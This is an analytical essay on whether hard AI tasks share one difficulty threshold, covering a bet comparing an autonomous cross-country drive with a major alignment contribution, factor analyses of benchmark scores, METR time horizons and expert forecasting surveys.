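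Robust self-replicating machines are the oddest item on Elverlin's list. In the 1940s, John von Neumann worked out how a machine could in principle build a copy of itself, including its instructions. In 2008, a 3D printer called RepRap printed many of the plastic parts for another RepRap, but people supplied the motors and electronics and assembled it. A machine that did everything itself would also have to make computer chips, and people need a worldwide supply chain to do that. Bacteria copy themselves reliably with no intelligence, so general intelligence isn't obviously what is missing, although designing a machine to do the same might take a great deal of it.

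### Difficulty that isn't reasoning

The date when machines first manage a physical task is a poor measure of how much intelligence the task requires. A car or robot also needs a suitable body, enough training data, very high reliability and legal permission, and the date depends on whichever requirement is met last.

Having a person control a robot remotely helps separate hardware problems from software problems. If the person can do the job well through the robot's cameras and motors, the hardware is good enough and any remaining problem lies in the software. In October 2025, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried NEO, a household humanoid from the company 1X, while a 1X employee operated it remotely. Putting three items in a dishwasher took about five minutes. A human was already doing the reasoning, so better reasoning would not have made much difference. Car hardware, by contrast, is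 good enough, since people have been able to drive cars well for over a century. According to Video Highlight's *Elon Musk*, Musk said in 2022 that humanoid robots lacked both the intelligence to find their own way around and a way to make them in large numbers, and that he expected the AI Tesla built for driving to help with the intelligence.

Data is scarcer for physical tasks than for language. Developers can train a language model on much of what people have written, but nobody has a comparable record of how people use their hands in kitchens. Driving companies can record ordinary traffic, but their recordings contain few of the rare events they most need. To fill this gap, Waymo (2026) built a model that generates artificial camera and lidar images, for example of a vehicle coming the wrong way down the road.

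Much of the difficulty of automating driving is in making it reliable. In 1995 a research car called Navlab steered itself for 98.2% of a trip across the United States, while people worked the pedals. *Tesla's First Coast-to-Coast Drive with Zero Human Intervention*, a post in the newsletter AGI Friday, compares such systems by counting "nines". A system that gets through a fraction p of miles without failing has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines. Navlab had 1.7. A good human driver who causes an accident every 500,000 miles has 5.7, and the newsletter estimates that Waymo has between 6 and 6.3. The comparison is loose because it counts a mile of human steering as a failure for Navlab but only accidents as failures for the others. Even so, Navlab could steer for most of the miles twenty-five years before there was a public driverless service, and engineers spent much of that time on situations that arise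 on a tiny share of miles.

A car can therefore do well on a long trip and still be seriously unreliable. If it needs someone to step in at random, once every m miles on average, the chance that it covers d miles without help is e^(−d/m).

| Average miles between necessary interventions | Chance of 3,000 miles without one | Chance of 20,000 miles without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | almost none |
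| 10,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 97% | 82% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 98% |

A car that needs help every 10,000 miles would usually cross the country without it. But human drivers in Waymo's comparison go about 265,000 miles between injury crashes. If every missed intervention injured someone, the car would have injury crashes over 25 times as often as those drivers when nobody was supervising it. Reimer thinks that matching human safety won't be enough, and that driverless cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" if companies want to expand.

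The law adds requirements that have little to do with how well a car drives. Under rules California adopted in April 2026, companies must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply to deploy an ordinary driverless car (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). They must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet out of an area within two minutes (California Insider, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). A car must also stay inside the area on its permit, even if it is good enough to drive anywhere.

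Most of these obstacles are much smaller for alignment research, which is largely writing and code, needs no permit, and allows for failed experiments. Elverlin could therefore lose the bet even if driving takes less intelligence, because AI could do valuable alignment research before it drives everywhere.

### Elverlin's bet

Under the terms of the bet in the comments on *OpenAI’s Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T*, the book must make a contribution to alignment research comparable to that of *Superintelligence*, and the drive must involve no human intervention "except for filling the gas tank etc."

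Elverlin loses the bet only if AI becomes able to make the drive more than three months after it becomes able to make the contribution. He would still win if cars had crossed the country in 2005, decades before any such contribution. But if the two tasks were equally difficult and only reasoning held either back, AI should become able to do both at about the same time. A drive that came long before the contribution would therefore win him the bet but count against the threshold claim.

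Teslas have already made similar drives. At the end of 2025 David Moss travelled 2,732 miles from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, in a Model 3. Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) calls it one of the first verified coast-to-coast drives with no interventions. A few weeks later Alex Roy and two companions went from Los Angeles to New York, 3,081 miles, in 58 hours and 22 minutes. Hurd (2026) reports in *A Tesla Actually Drove Itself from Los Angeles to New York* that the car drove through snow squalls and that the software disengaged only once, when Roy touched the wheel by accident. When one member of the team was left behind at a rest stop in Pennsylvania, the others let the car make a 90-minute detour to fetch him rather than intervene.

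Roy's trip ran in the opposite direction and started in Los Angeles instead of San Francisco, but it comes close to what Elverlin described. In both cars, however, someone sat ready to take over, as Tesla requires. The successes are also selected, since Roy's team had been testing each new version of the software on the route, and people hear about the longest streaks, not the typical ones. Richman (2026) writes in *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* that Moss reported a streak of 20,000 miles in July 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 reported in *特斯拉车主达成新纪录！FSD连续行驶2万英里全程无接管* (2026) that his previous streak had ended at 12,961 miles, when heavy snow and cold in rural Wisconsin made him take over.

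Other drivers have had worse experiences. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) describes one driver's account of a Tesla running a recent version that failed to stop at an active railway crossing in August and nearly hit a train. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported on a crash that killed a man while a Tesla's driver-assistance system was on. These cases don't establish how often such failures happen, but they show why an uneventful supervised trip is weak evidence that the car could drive safely without supervision.

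Read literally, the terms rule out intervention but not supervision, so D is no later than January 2026. Elverlin could then lose only if AI could already match *Superintelligence* before late October 2025. Nobody has pointed to a contribution of that size from any system of the time, so on this reading he has almost certainly won. A stricter reading would require an empty driver's seat and a success rate close to a person's. D probably hasn't arrived by that standard, since the company with the strongest driverless record has just stopped driving on freeways, and Elverlin could still lose if AI makes the contribution first.

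The book half of the bet is harder to date. Much of what *Superintelligence* achieved in 2014 was to gather scattered arguments and persuade people outside a very small field to take them seriously. AI can't repeat that now, because the arguments are well known and are in its training data. Influence also takes years to appear, whereas the bet depends on a gap of three months. The two sides would have to agree on a substitute test. Alignment researchers could blindly judge long works by AI and by people, and say whether any contained new ideas as useful as Bostrom's. Or the two sides could train a capable model only on text from before 2014, ask it about the dangers of advanced AI, and see how much of the book it produced beyond what was already in that text. In either test, the AI would have to work without human help, as the car must.

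If no AI has made such a contribution yet, then on the literal reading the drive is already more than ten months ahead. This is some evidence that the drive is the easier task, particularly since the car also had to overcome physical obstacles that an author doesn't face.

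## Whether AI abilities rise together: studies of benchmark scores

Elverlin's bet compares only two tasks. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with an agreed way of scoring them, let researchers compare dozens of tasks across hundreds of AI models. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. But even two perfectly correlated abilities can become usable years apart, so this pattern doesn't show that hard tasks share one difficulty threshold, though it may seem to.

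### How researchers look for a common factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single factor, g, explained this. The strongest factor in human test scores typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation, as Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Researchers now apply Spearman's approach to language models, using benchmarks in place of mental tests.

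They start from a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and calculate how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlates. They then look for the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, meaning variation between models. This sum is the first principal component. Factor analysis is a close relative that sets aside variation peculiar to one benchmark. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component captures a share of the variance equal to

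(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks. The first principal component captured 79% of the variance in scores. It would capture 8% if the benchmarks were unrelated and 81% if every pair correlated at 0.79.

Even a table of random numbers has a largest component, so researchers compare their results with random tables of the same shape. Zhu's first component captured as much variance as 9.5 average benchmarks, while in 95% of random tables the first component captured less than 1.8 benchmarks' worth. Zhu's second component captured only 0.9 benchmarks' worth, less than random data could produce, so one factor was enough by this test.

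Item response theory, which psychologists use to design exams, also estimates how hard each task is. The chance that a model of ability θ solves a task is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the task's difficulty and a is its steepness. A model whose ability equals b solves the task half the time. The larger a is, the faster a model's chances improve as its ability passes b. Factor analysis tests whether a single θ can account for the scores on every task. The threshold claim is about whether hard tasks have similar values of b.

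### One large factor

Early studies found different numbers of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Larger models tended to score higher on all three, but models further trained to follow instructions were better at reasoning and worse at language modelling. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found one dominant factor. They thought "achievement" was a better name for it than "intelligence", because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

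In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used the same regularity to predict model performance. Scaling laws predict a model's performance from the computing power used to train it, and researchers normally have to train a series of models to find them. Ruan and his co-authors instead compressed public benchmark scores into a few numbers for each model and used those to predict its other abilities. They assumed that model families differ in how efficiently they turn computing power into capabilities, but that the same few underlying capabilities describe them all.

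Most studies from 2026 also find one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds one across widely used benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds one that explains almost 70% of the variance, along with up to two smaller ones. *AGC-Bench* (2026), which covers creativity, finds one that remains after a statistical adjustment for reasoning ability. The exception is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers tests of behaviour, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests.

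| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by one factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 | 8 safety benchmarks | 47% |

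On the safety tests, how strictly a model refused requests had almost no relation to how truthful it was. This suggests that these methods can find separate factors where they exist, and that they do not automatically produce a large factor like the one among tests of ability.

The number of smaller factors is still unclear. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used the same comparison with random data as Zhu, but found support for five factors, or six after removing the effect of model size. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one of the main reasons such studies conflict is that the population of models changes.

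In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed how over 4,000 openly available models answered individual questions on six benchmarks. They preferred to describe the results with one general factor that affects every question, plus a separate factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose reliably with model size. After accounting for the general factor, larger models still did better on the factor specific to a test of broad knowledge, but size made almost no difference to the factors specific to two difficult reasoning tests. The factor specific to following instructions depended on how developers had tuned a model, not on its size. So developers can change some abilities separately, even with a strong general factor.

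### What Epoch's index leaves out

The best-known single measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which applies the item-response formula to a model's score on a whole benchmark instead of its chance of solving one task. The fit can place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they never took the same test, for example when each shares some benchmarks with a third model.

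Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using a single number to represent each model's capability. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Epoch AI sets the published scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field.

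Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how models differ in ways that a single capability score misses. The first principal component of the benchmark scores captured about half the variance. The second was borderline significant and separated models that were good at operating software through many steps from models that were good at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models at the software end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness" in the title.

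Epoch distinguishes two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch took Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. A year later, Claude helped produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct. Either explanation could account for that, depending on how much effort Anthropic put into mathematics in between.

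Zhu tested whether several factors predict benchmark scores better than a single number does. He hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the others. On four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, a simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The three factors did better with the prediction methods that fitted best, but the average did better with others. One number therefore captures most of the differences between general-purpose models, though probably not all.

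### One factor, three years apart

Ho and colleagues estimated that the ability of the best models had been rising by 0.55 units a year on their original scale. Suppose that writing experiment code and planning a research programme both depend on this one ability and nothing else. Both have a steepness of 4, but coding has a difficulty of 2.00 and planning has a difficulty of 3.65. (The rate of progress is real, but the tasks' difficulties and steepness are invented.)

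| Year | Ability of the best model | Success at coding | Success at planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.55 | 90% | 1% |
| 2 | 3.10 | 99% | 10% |
| 3 | 3.65 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 4 | 4.20 | over 99.9% | 90% |

The best model reaches a 50% success rate at planning exactly three years after it does so at coding, because (3.65 − 2.00)/0.55 = 3. Yet the two tasks share a single factor perfectly. To see this, write P for the chance of success and rearrange the formula:

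ln(P/(1 − P)) = a(θ − b).

The log-odds of success, on the left-hand side, are always 6.6 lower for planning than for coding. Two variables that always differ by the same amount correlate perfectly, so the log-odds for planning and coding do too, whether the time gap is three weeks or thirty years.

Raw percentages can understate how closely abilities rise together. The two columns of success rates in the table correlate at only 0.54, because coding nears its ceiling before planning has risen far above zero. But the five models rank in the same order in both columns, so the rank correlation is 1. Epoch AI uses rank correlations for a similar reason, and finds a median of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

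Factor studies usually discard information about how hard each benchmark is before the analysis begins. Zhu and Krakauer, for example, both rescaled every benchmark to have the same average and spread, which removes any sign that one is harder than another. A common factor is therefore compatible with the threshold claim but cannot establish it, because that requires comparing the values of b.

Ho and colleagues estimated difficulties for whole benchmarks. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a large set of puzzles like Winograd schemas, at 0. GPT-5 had an ability of 2.65, and the hardest benchmarks had difficulties well above that. At 0.55 units a year, even the distance from WinoGrande to GPT-5 is nearly five years of progress. So the method behind Epoch's index, which assumes a single ability, still finds that benchmarks differ in difficulty by years of progress.

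This is only moderate evidence against the threshold claim. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them. Researchers also write harder benchmarks once models have mastered the old ones, so some of the spread in difficulty is deliberate. And a defender of the claim could say that WinoGrande was never one of the hard tasks it covers.

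Two tasks with the same b can also arrive at different times if they need different levels of reliability. The ability needed for a success rate of r is

θ = b + ln(r/(1 − r))/a.

With the numbers above, the best model takes about two years to go from 50% to 99%, and over four years to go from 50% to 99.99%. A task like driving, which is useful only when failures are very rare, could therefore come years after an equally difficult task where succeeding half the time is useful. If *a* were five times larger, the four years would shrink to about ten months. The kind of switch Ruthenis describes would require tasks to have both similar difficulties and steep curves.

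### Time horizons in different domains

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The model itself usually works for much less time. In the item-response formula, the logarithm of the task's length replaces b and the logarithm of the model's horizon replaces θ. On METR's software tasks, the steepness is about 0.6 per doubling of length, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. At this steepness, a model's horizon at 80% reliability is about a fifth of its horizon at 50%.

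METR first measured the horizon on software and research tasks, where it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to other kinds of work, mostly using published scores and rougher estimates of how long the tasks take people.

| Domain | Horizon of the best models in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | Doubling every 2–6 months |
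| Computer use, such as clicking through websites | 40–100 times shorter | About as fast |
| Tesla's driving software | Measured differently, by time between interventions | Doubling about every 20 months |

As in the worked example, the abilities were improving at similar rates, but computer use was well behind. At one doubling every four months, a fiftyfold gap (5.6 doublings) is a lag of just under two years, close to METR's own estimate of about two years. Some of the difficulty had little to do with reasoning. The paper introducing OSWorld, a test of computer use, reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the 550 failures examined. METR doubted that this could explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where models can read a page's underlying structure.

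Driving was improving much more slowly. At METR's estimated rate, the time between interventions takes five and a half years to grow tenfold, while a horizon that doubles every four months takes about thirteen months. METR used Tesla owners' reports and tracking apps, so the estimate covers only one company's product, and METR noted that Waymo was probably far ahead. Still, the estimate shows that abilities can all improve exponentially while the gaps between them grow.

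METR also found that a task's length is sometimes a poor guide to its difficulty. On one benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so calculating a time horizon from these scores would give an absurdly long one. Similarly, Epoch AI points out that AI could quickly find information in texts that would take people days to read, while the best systems completed only a little over 40% of OSWorld's tasks, most of which take people a couple of minutes.

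In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons on a larger set of software tasks and found the same long-run doubling time, 196 days. By May, the new set was also too easy to measure the best models reliably. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

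Abilities are uneven even among software tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, for which the formula predicts success rates between about 44% and 59% on these tasks. Two tasks that take a person the same time can thus have very different values of b for a model.

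### Why scores might rise together without a shared ability

Krakauer points out that later AI models are better than early ones at everything, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate if the sample covers enough years. Shoe size correlates with reading ability among children of different ages for a similar reason, since older children have bigger feet and more schooling. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the first factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With so few models, he could not rule out that the true drop was zero or twice as large.

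This adjustment is appropriate for finding out whether developers could build a model with one ability but not another, because that requires comparing models from the same period. If we want to predict when abilities will arrive, we should keep the trend, since it shows how they change over time. The factor that remains after Zhu's adjustment suggests that, even among models released at about the same time, those that are better at one thing tend to be better at most things.

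Even among models released together, nearly all are trained on overlapping collections of internet text, so their scores may correlate because of this shared data rather than a common mechanism. Hardy and colleagues note that many entries on the public leaderboard they studied are modified or merged versions of a few base models, so 4,000 models provide far fewer than 4,000 independent observations.

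The findings also depend on which benchmarks and models the studies include. METR observes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. Benchmarks hardly test the main skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid jobs in the United States. Zhu left out the only benchmark that uses images because too few models had scores on it. The samples also consist almost entirely of general-purpose models. A chess engine or an early Waymo car would have no score on most of these tests, so a strong common factor among language models doesn't show that narrow systems are impossible.

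Scores may also rise together because developers work on many skills at once. Ho and colleagues tested a narrower possibility, that companies train for particular tests, by comparing benchmarks on which AI companies had published results with benchmarks on which none had. Models appeared only 0.12 units more capable on the first group, less than three months of progress, and the difference could easily have been chance. This is mild evidence that companies don't train narrowly for particular tests. It doesn't show whether they train separately for coding, mathematics and science, because that would raise scores in those subjects on both groups of benchmarks.

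If the common factor comes partly from developers' choices, it could weaken when their methods favour some skills over others. Krakauer found signs of this on four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after models trained for step-by-step reasoning arrived in late 2024. The later figure is very weak evidence because it rests on four models. The high share in Zhu's data from July 2026 does not suggest a continuing decline, but his sample covers a wider range of models, which tends to raise correlations.

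In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. He also believed that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research by concentrating on it, but the company was prioritizing automated alignment research and self-improving AI. If he is right, a single θ will describe progress less well, and developers will have some control over which abilities come first, though less over those they cannot measure well.

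## What surveys and forecasting models assume about the gap between tasks

Benchmarks can compare only tasks that existing models have attempted. For tasks further off, we have to rely on forecasts, and anyone who gives dates for several tasks implicitly takes a position on the threshold claim. The time between AI achieving one task and achieving another depends on both the difference in their difficulty and the speed of progress. A forecaster who expects AI to achieve hard tasks close together may therefore think they are about equally difficult, or may expect progress so fast that differences in difficulty add little time.

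### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The response rate was 15%. Each respondent gave forecasts for four of 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, if it chose to.

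The combined forecasts gave 33 of the tasks at least even odds of becoming feasible within ten years. Six were expected to take longer.

| Task | Year with even odds |
|---|---|
| Work out the equations governing a virtual world | 2035 |
| Replicate a machine learning paper | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 |
| Carry out a machine learning study and write the paper | 2042 |
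| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium problem | 2050 |

Someone who thought all six tasks shared a threshold would give the same range of dates for each, even if they were very unsure when AI would reach it. The fifteen-year spread therefore suggests that few respondents believed these tasks shared a threshold.

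Grace and her colleagues did not ask about alignment research or catastrophic acts. Their closest question to a dangerous task was about finding and patching a security flaw in widely used software, since attackers also need to find flaws. Respondents expected AI to be able to do this by 2033, at least nine years before it could carry out a machine learning study. If the first task stands in for dangerous tasks and the second for alignment research, respondents expected the opposite of the ordering claim. The comparison is loose, though, because finding one flaw is much easier than causing a catastrophe.

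### How the task predictions fared

The forecast for long-standing mathematical problems was about 24 years too late. The question required AI to solve one "without more input from humans". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't qualify, because Alpöge worked on it with Claude for months. But OpenAI's model settled open problems in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt.

Respondents expected AI to prove publishable theorems five years before it solved the famous problems. It is less clear that AI can prove such theorems yet, because the task includes deciding what to prove, and OpenAI chose the problems for its model. AI may therefore have done the task that respondents placed last of 39 before the one they placed second to last. They also expected a robot to be able to wire a house ten years before AI solved the famous problems, but nobody has publicly demonstrated a robot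 that can do this.

Their forecasts were more accurate for software. They gave AI even odds of being able to do each of two tasks by 2028: build a payment website from scratch and fine-tune a language model. AI agents could do both by late 2026. AI is also on course to carry out the machine learning study well before 2042, since OpenAI's "research intern" already completes well-defined projects, although people often have to step in.

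The forecasts were too late by amounts ranging from a couple of years for software to more than two decades for mathematics. If the errors had all been the same size, the order of the tasks would still have been right. Because the errors varied so much, such forecasts are probably a poor guide to whether AI will be able to do alignment research before it can do dangerous tasks.

### Every task, but not every job

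The survey also asked in two ways when machines would surpass people at everything. "High-level machine intelligence" meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" meant that machines could do the same for every occupation. Respondents gave even odds to high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and to full automation of labor by 2116.

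Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that are better and cheaper at every task should be able to do every job. This makes the 69-year gap very hard to interpret as a belief about difficulty. Respondents also expected machines to surpass people at every task three years before solving a famous mathematical problem, even though solving it is a task. Different people answered the different questions, so individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves, but the combined answers are inconsistent.

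The gap also appeared in the 2016 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers expected full automation of labor to take 122 years, far longer than they expected for all tasks. Grace and her colleagues do not know why. One possible reason is that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Another is that people answering about all occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon. Some may also have been thinking of when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

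Even a smaller change of wording made a large difference. Respondents who gave the year by which they thought machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving implied a wait of 17 years, while those who gave the probability that it would arrive by certain years implied 34 years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools the questions about tasks and occupations and gets a median of 2073, which is a compromise between two incompatible sets of answers.

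Comparisons among the 39 tasks are more trustworthy because those questions shared a format, but they still show only what researchers believe. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, recommends treating the answers as rough estimates. Beliefs can also change quickly while a task's difficulty presumably stays the same. According to The Decoder's *A survey of 2778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*, the expected date for an AI-written bestseller moved from about 2038 to about 2030 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

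The peer-reviewed version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues adds a longer comparison, from 2016 to 2023. Over that period, the date by which researchers expected machines to surpass people at every task moved 14 years earlier, but their forecasts for 15 of the 18 individual tasks compared moved later. In 2023, researchers therefore expected less time between machines doing those 15 tasks and machines surpassing people at every task than they had in 2016.

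### The effective FLOP gap

A forecast date combines a belief about difficulty with a belief about the speed of progress. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, separates them by measuring difficulty as the amount of computing needed to train a system. Researchers count computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Effective* FLOP also account for better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computing, each operation counts as two effective FLOP.

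Davidson's effective FLOP gap is how many times as much effective compute it takes to train an AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks in the economy as one that can readily do 20% of them, weighted by their value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year.

His best guess is four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, crossing that gap takes four years, and if it grows a hundredfold a year, it takes two. In general,

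years to cross = log₁₀(gap) / log₁₀(yearly growth).

| Gap | Effective compute grows about threefold a year | Tenfold | Hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 times | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| 10,000 times | 8 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 100 million times | 16 years | 8 years | 4 years |

Tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power is realistic. Epoch AI estimated that computing power grows fourfold each year, so algorithms would only have to become two and a half times as efficient each year.

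The top row is the strong threshold claim, that a system able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks can do them all. A weaker version allows a large gap. For example, AI might do 30% of tasks after a thousandfold increase and all the rest after a ten-thousandfold increase. Davidson's model instead assumes that the share of tasks AI can do rises gradually across the gap, though he gives about a 6% chance to a substantial jump near the human level.

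The evidence for the size of the gap is weak, and he considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as training GPT-2, and he guesses that two more increases of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. A comparison with human brains gives a smaller estimate. If a brain 10% larger adds about five IQ points, one ten times larger would add about 120. A model ten times larger might need a hundred times the training compute, which would make the gap two orders of magnitude. This comparison doesn't account for the possibility that AI will be far better than people at some tasks but not others, as current models are. Fairly limited systems could then automate many tasks, which would widen the gap.

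Davidson then simulated how fast developers would cross it. With his best-guess inputs, the crossing takes about 12 years if only human investment drives it, and about five if AI also helps improve algorithms and chips and speeds up economic growth. He varied the inputs in 10,000 simulations and got a median of about three years, with 80% of results between 0.8 and 12.5 years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to Mount Everest, which is continuous but still too steep to ski down. Progress can therefore be gradual, as Christiano expects, and still be very fast.

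A smaller gap also delays AGI in this model, if the compute needed for AGI stays the same, because systems that can automate much of AI research arrive only shortly before AGI and have less time to speed up progress. They would also have less time to help with alignment research, so the closer the threshold claim is to the truth, the less of this help developers can expect before AGI.

### Newer models and expert panels

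The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives separate milestones for the automation of coding and for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) also treats research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, as a separate stage after coding, so it assumes that parts of AI research differ in difficulty. The model predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group now expects less help from AI before then.

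METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) replaces the earlier model's 33 parameters with eight. It tracks the share of AI research that AI has automated, and its median forecast is that this share passes 99% in late 2032. The result does not depend on fully automating coding or on superhuman research taste. In this model, tasks can therefore differ in difficulty and AI can still do nearly all of them within a few years.

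The Forecasting Research Institute's panel implies a much longer wait. In April and May 2026, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) about several milestones. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

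| Forecast | Earlier milestone | Later milestone | Years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, median simulation | 20% of cognitive tasks | All cognitive tasks | 3 |
| Panel's superforecasters | Eight-hour software tasks, 2028 | AGI, 2047 | 19 |
| Panel's experts | Eight-hour software tasks, 2030 | AGI, 2050 | 20 |

The panel's software milestone requires 80% reliability. Its AGI dates are when panelists expect most of the panel to agree that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100, so they include time for the product to reach the market and convince people. Even so, the twenty-year wait is very long. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would increase by twenty orders of magnitude over that time, far beyond the top of Davidson's range. To keep the increase to even eight orders of magnitude, growth would have to average only about two and a half times a year. The experts must expect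 a sharp slowdown, a much wider gap, or obstacles that more compute won't remove.

Experts' near-term forecasts have been too cautious. The median expert expected the best model to handle 3.4-hour software tasks at 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured a model at 3.1 hours. In an earlier round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, experts predicted a score of 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of the benchmark's questions soon after that survey closed.

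However, better predictions of benchmark scores might not settle the disagreement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that, in a survey of forecasts for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that respondents to the same survey were about right on benchmarks overall, and that their median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. People who agree about next year's scores can still disagree by decades about AGI if they disagree about how much harder the remaining tasks are.

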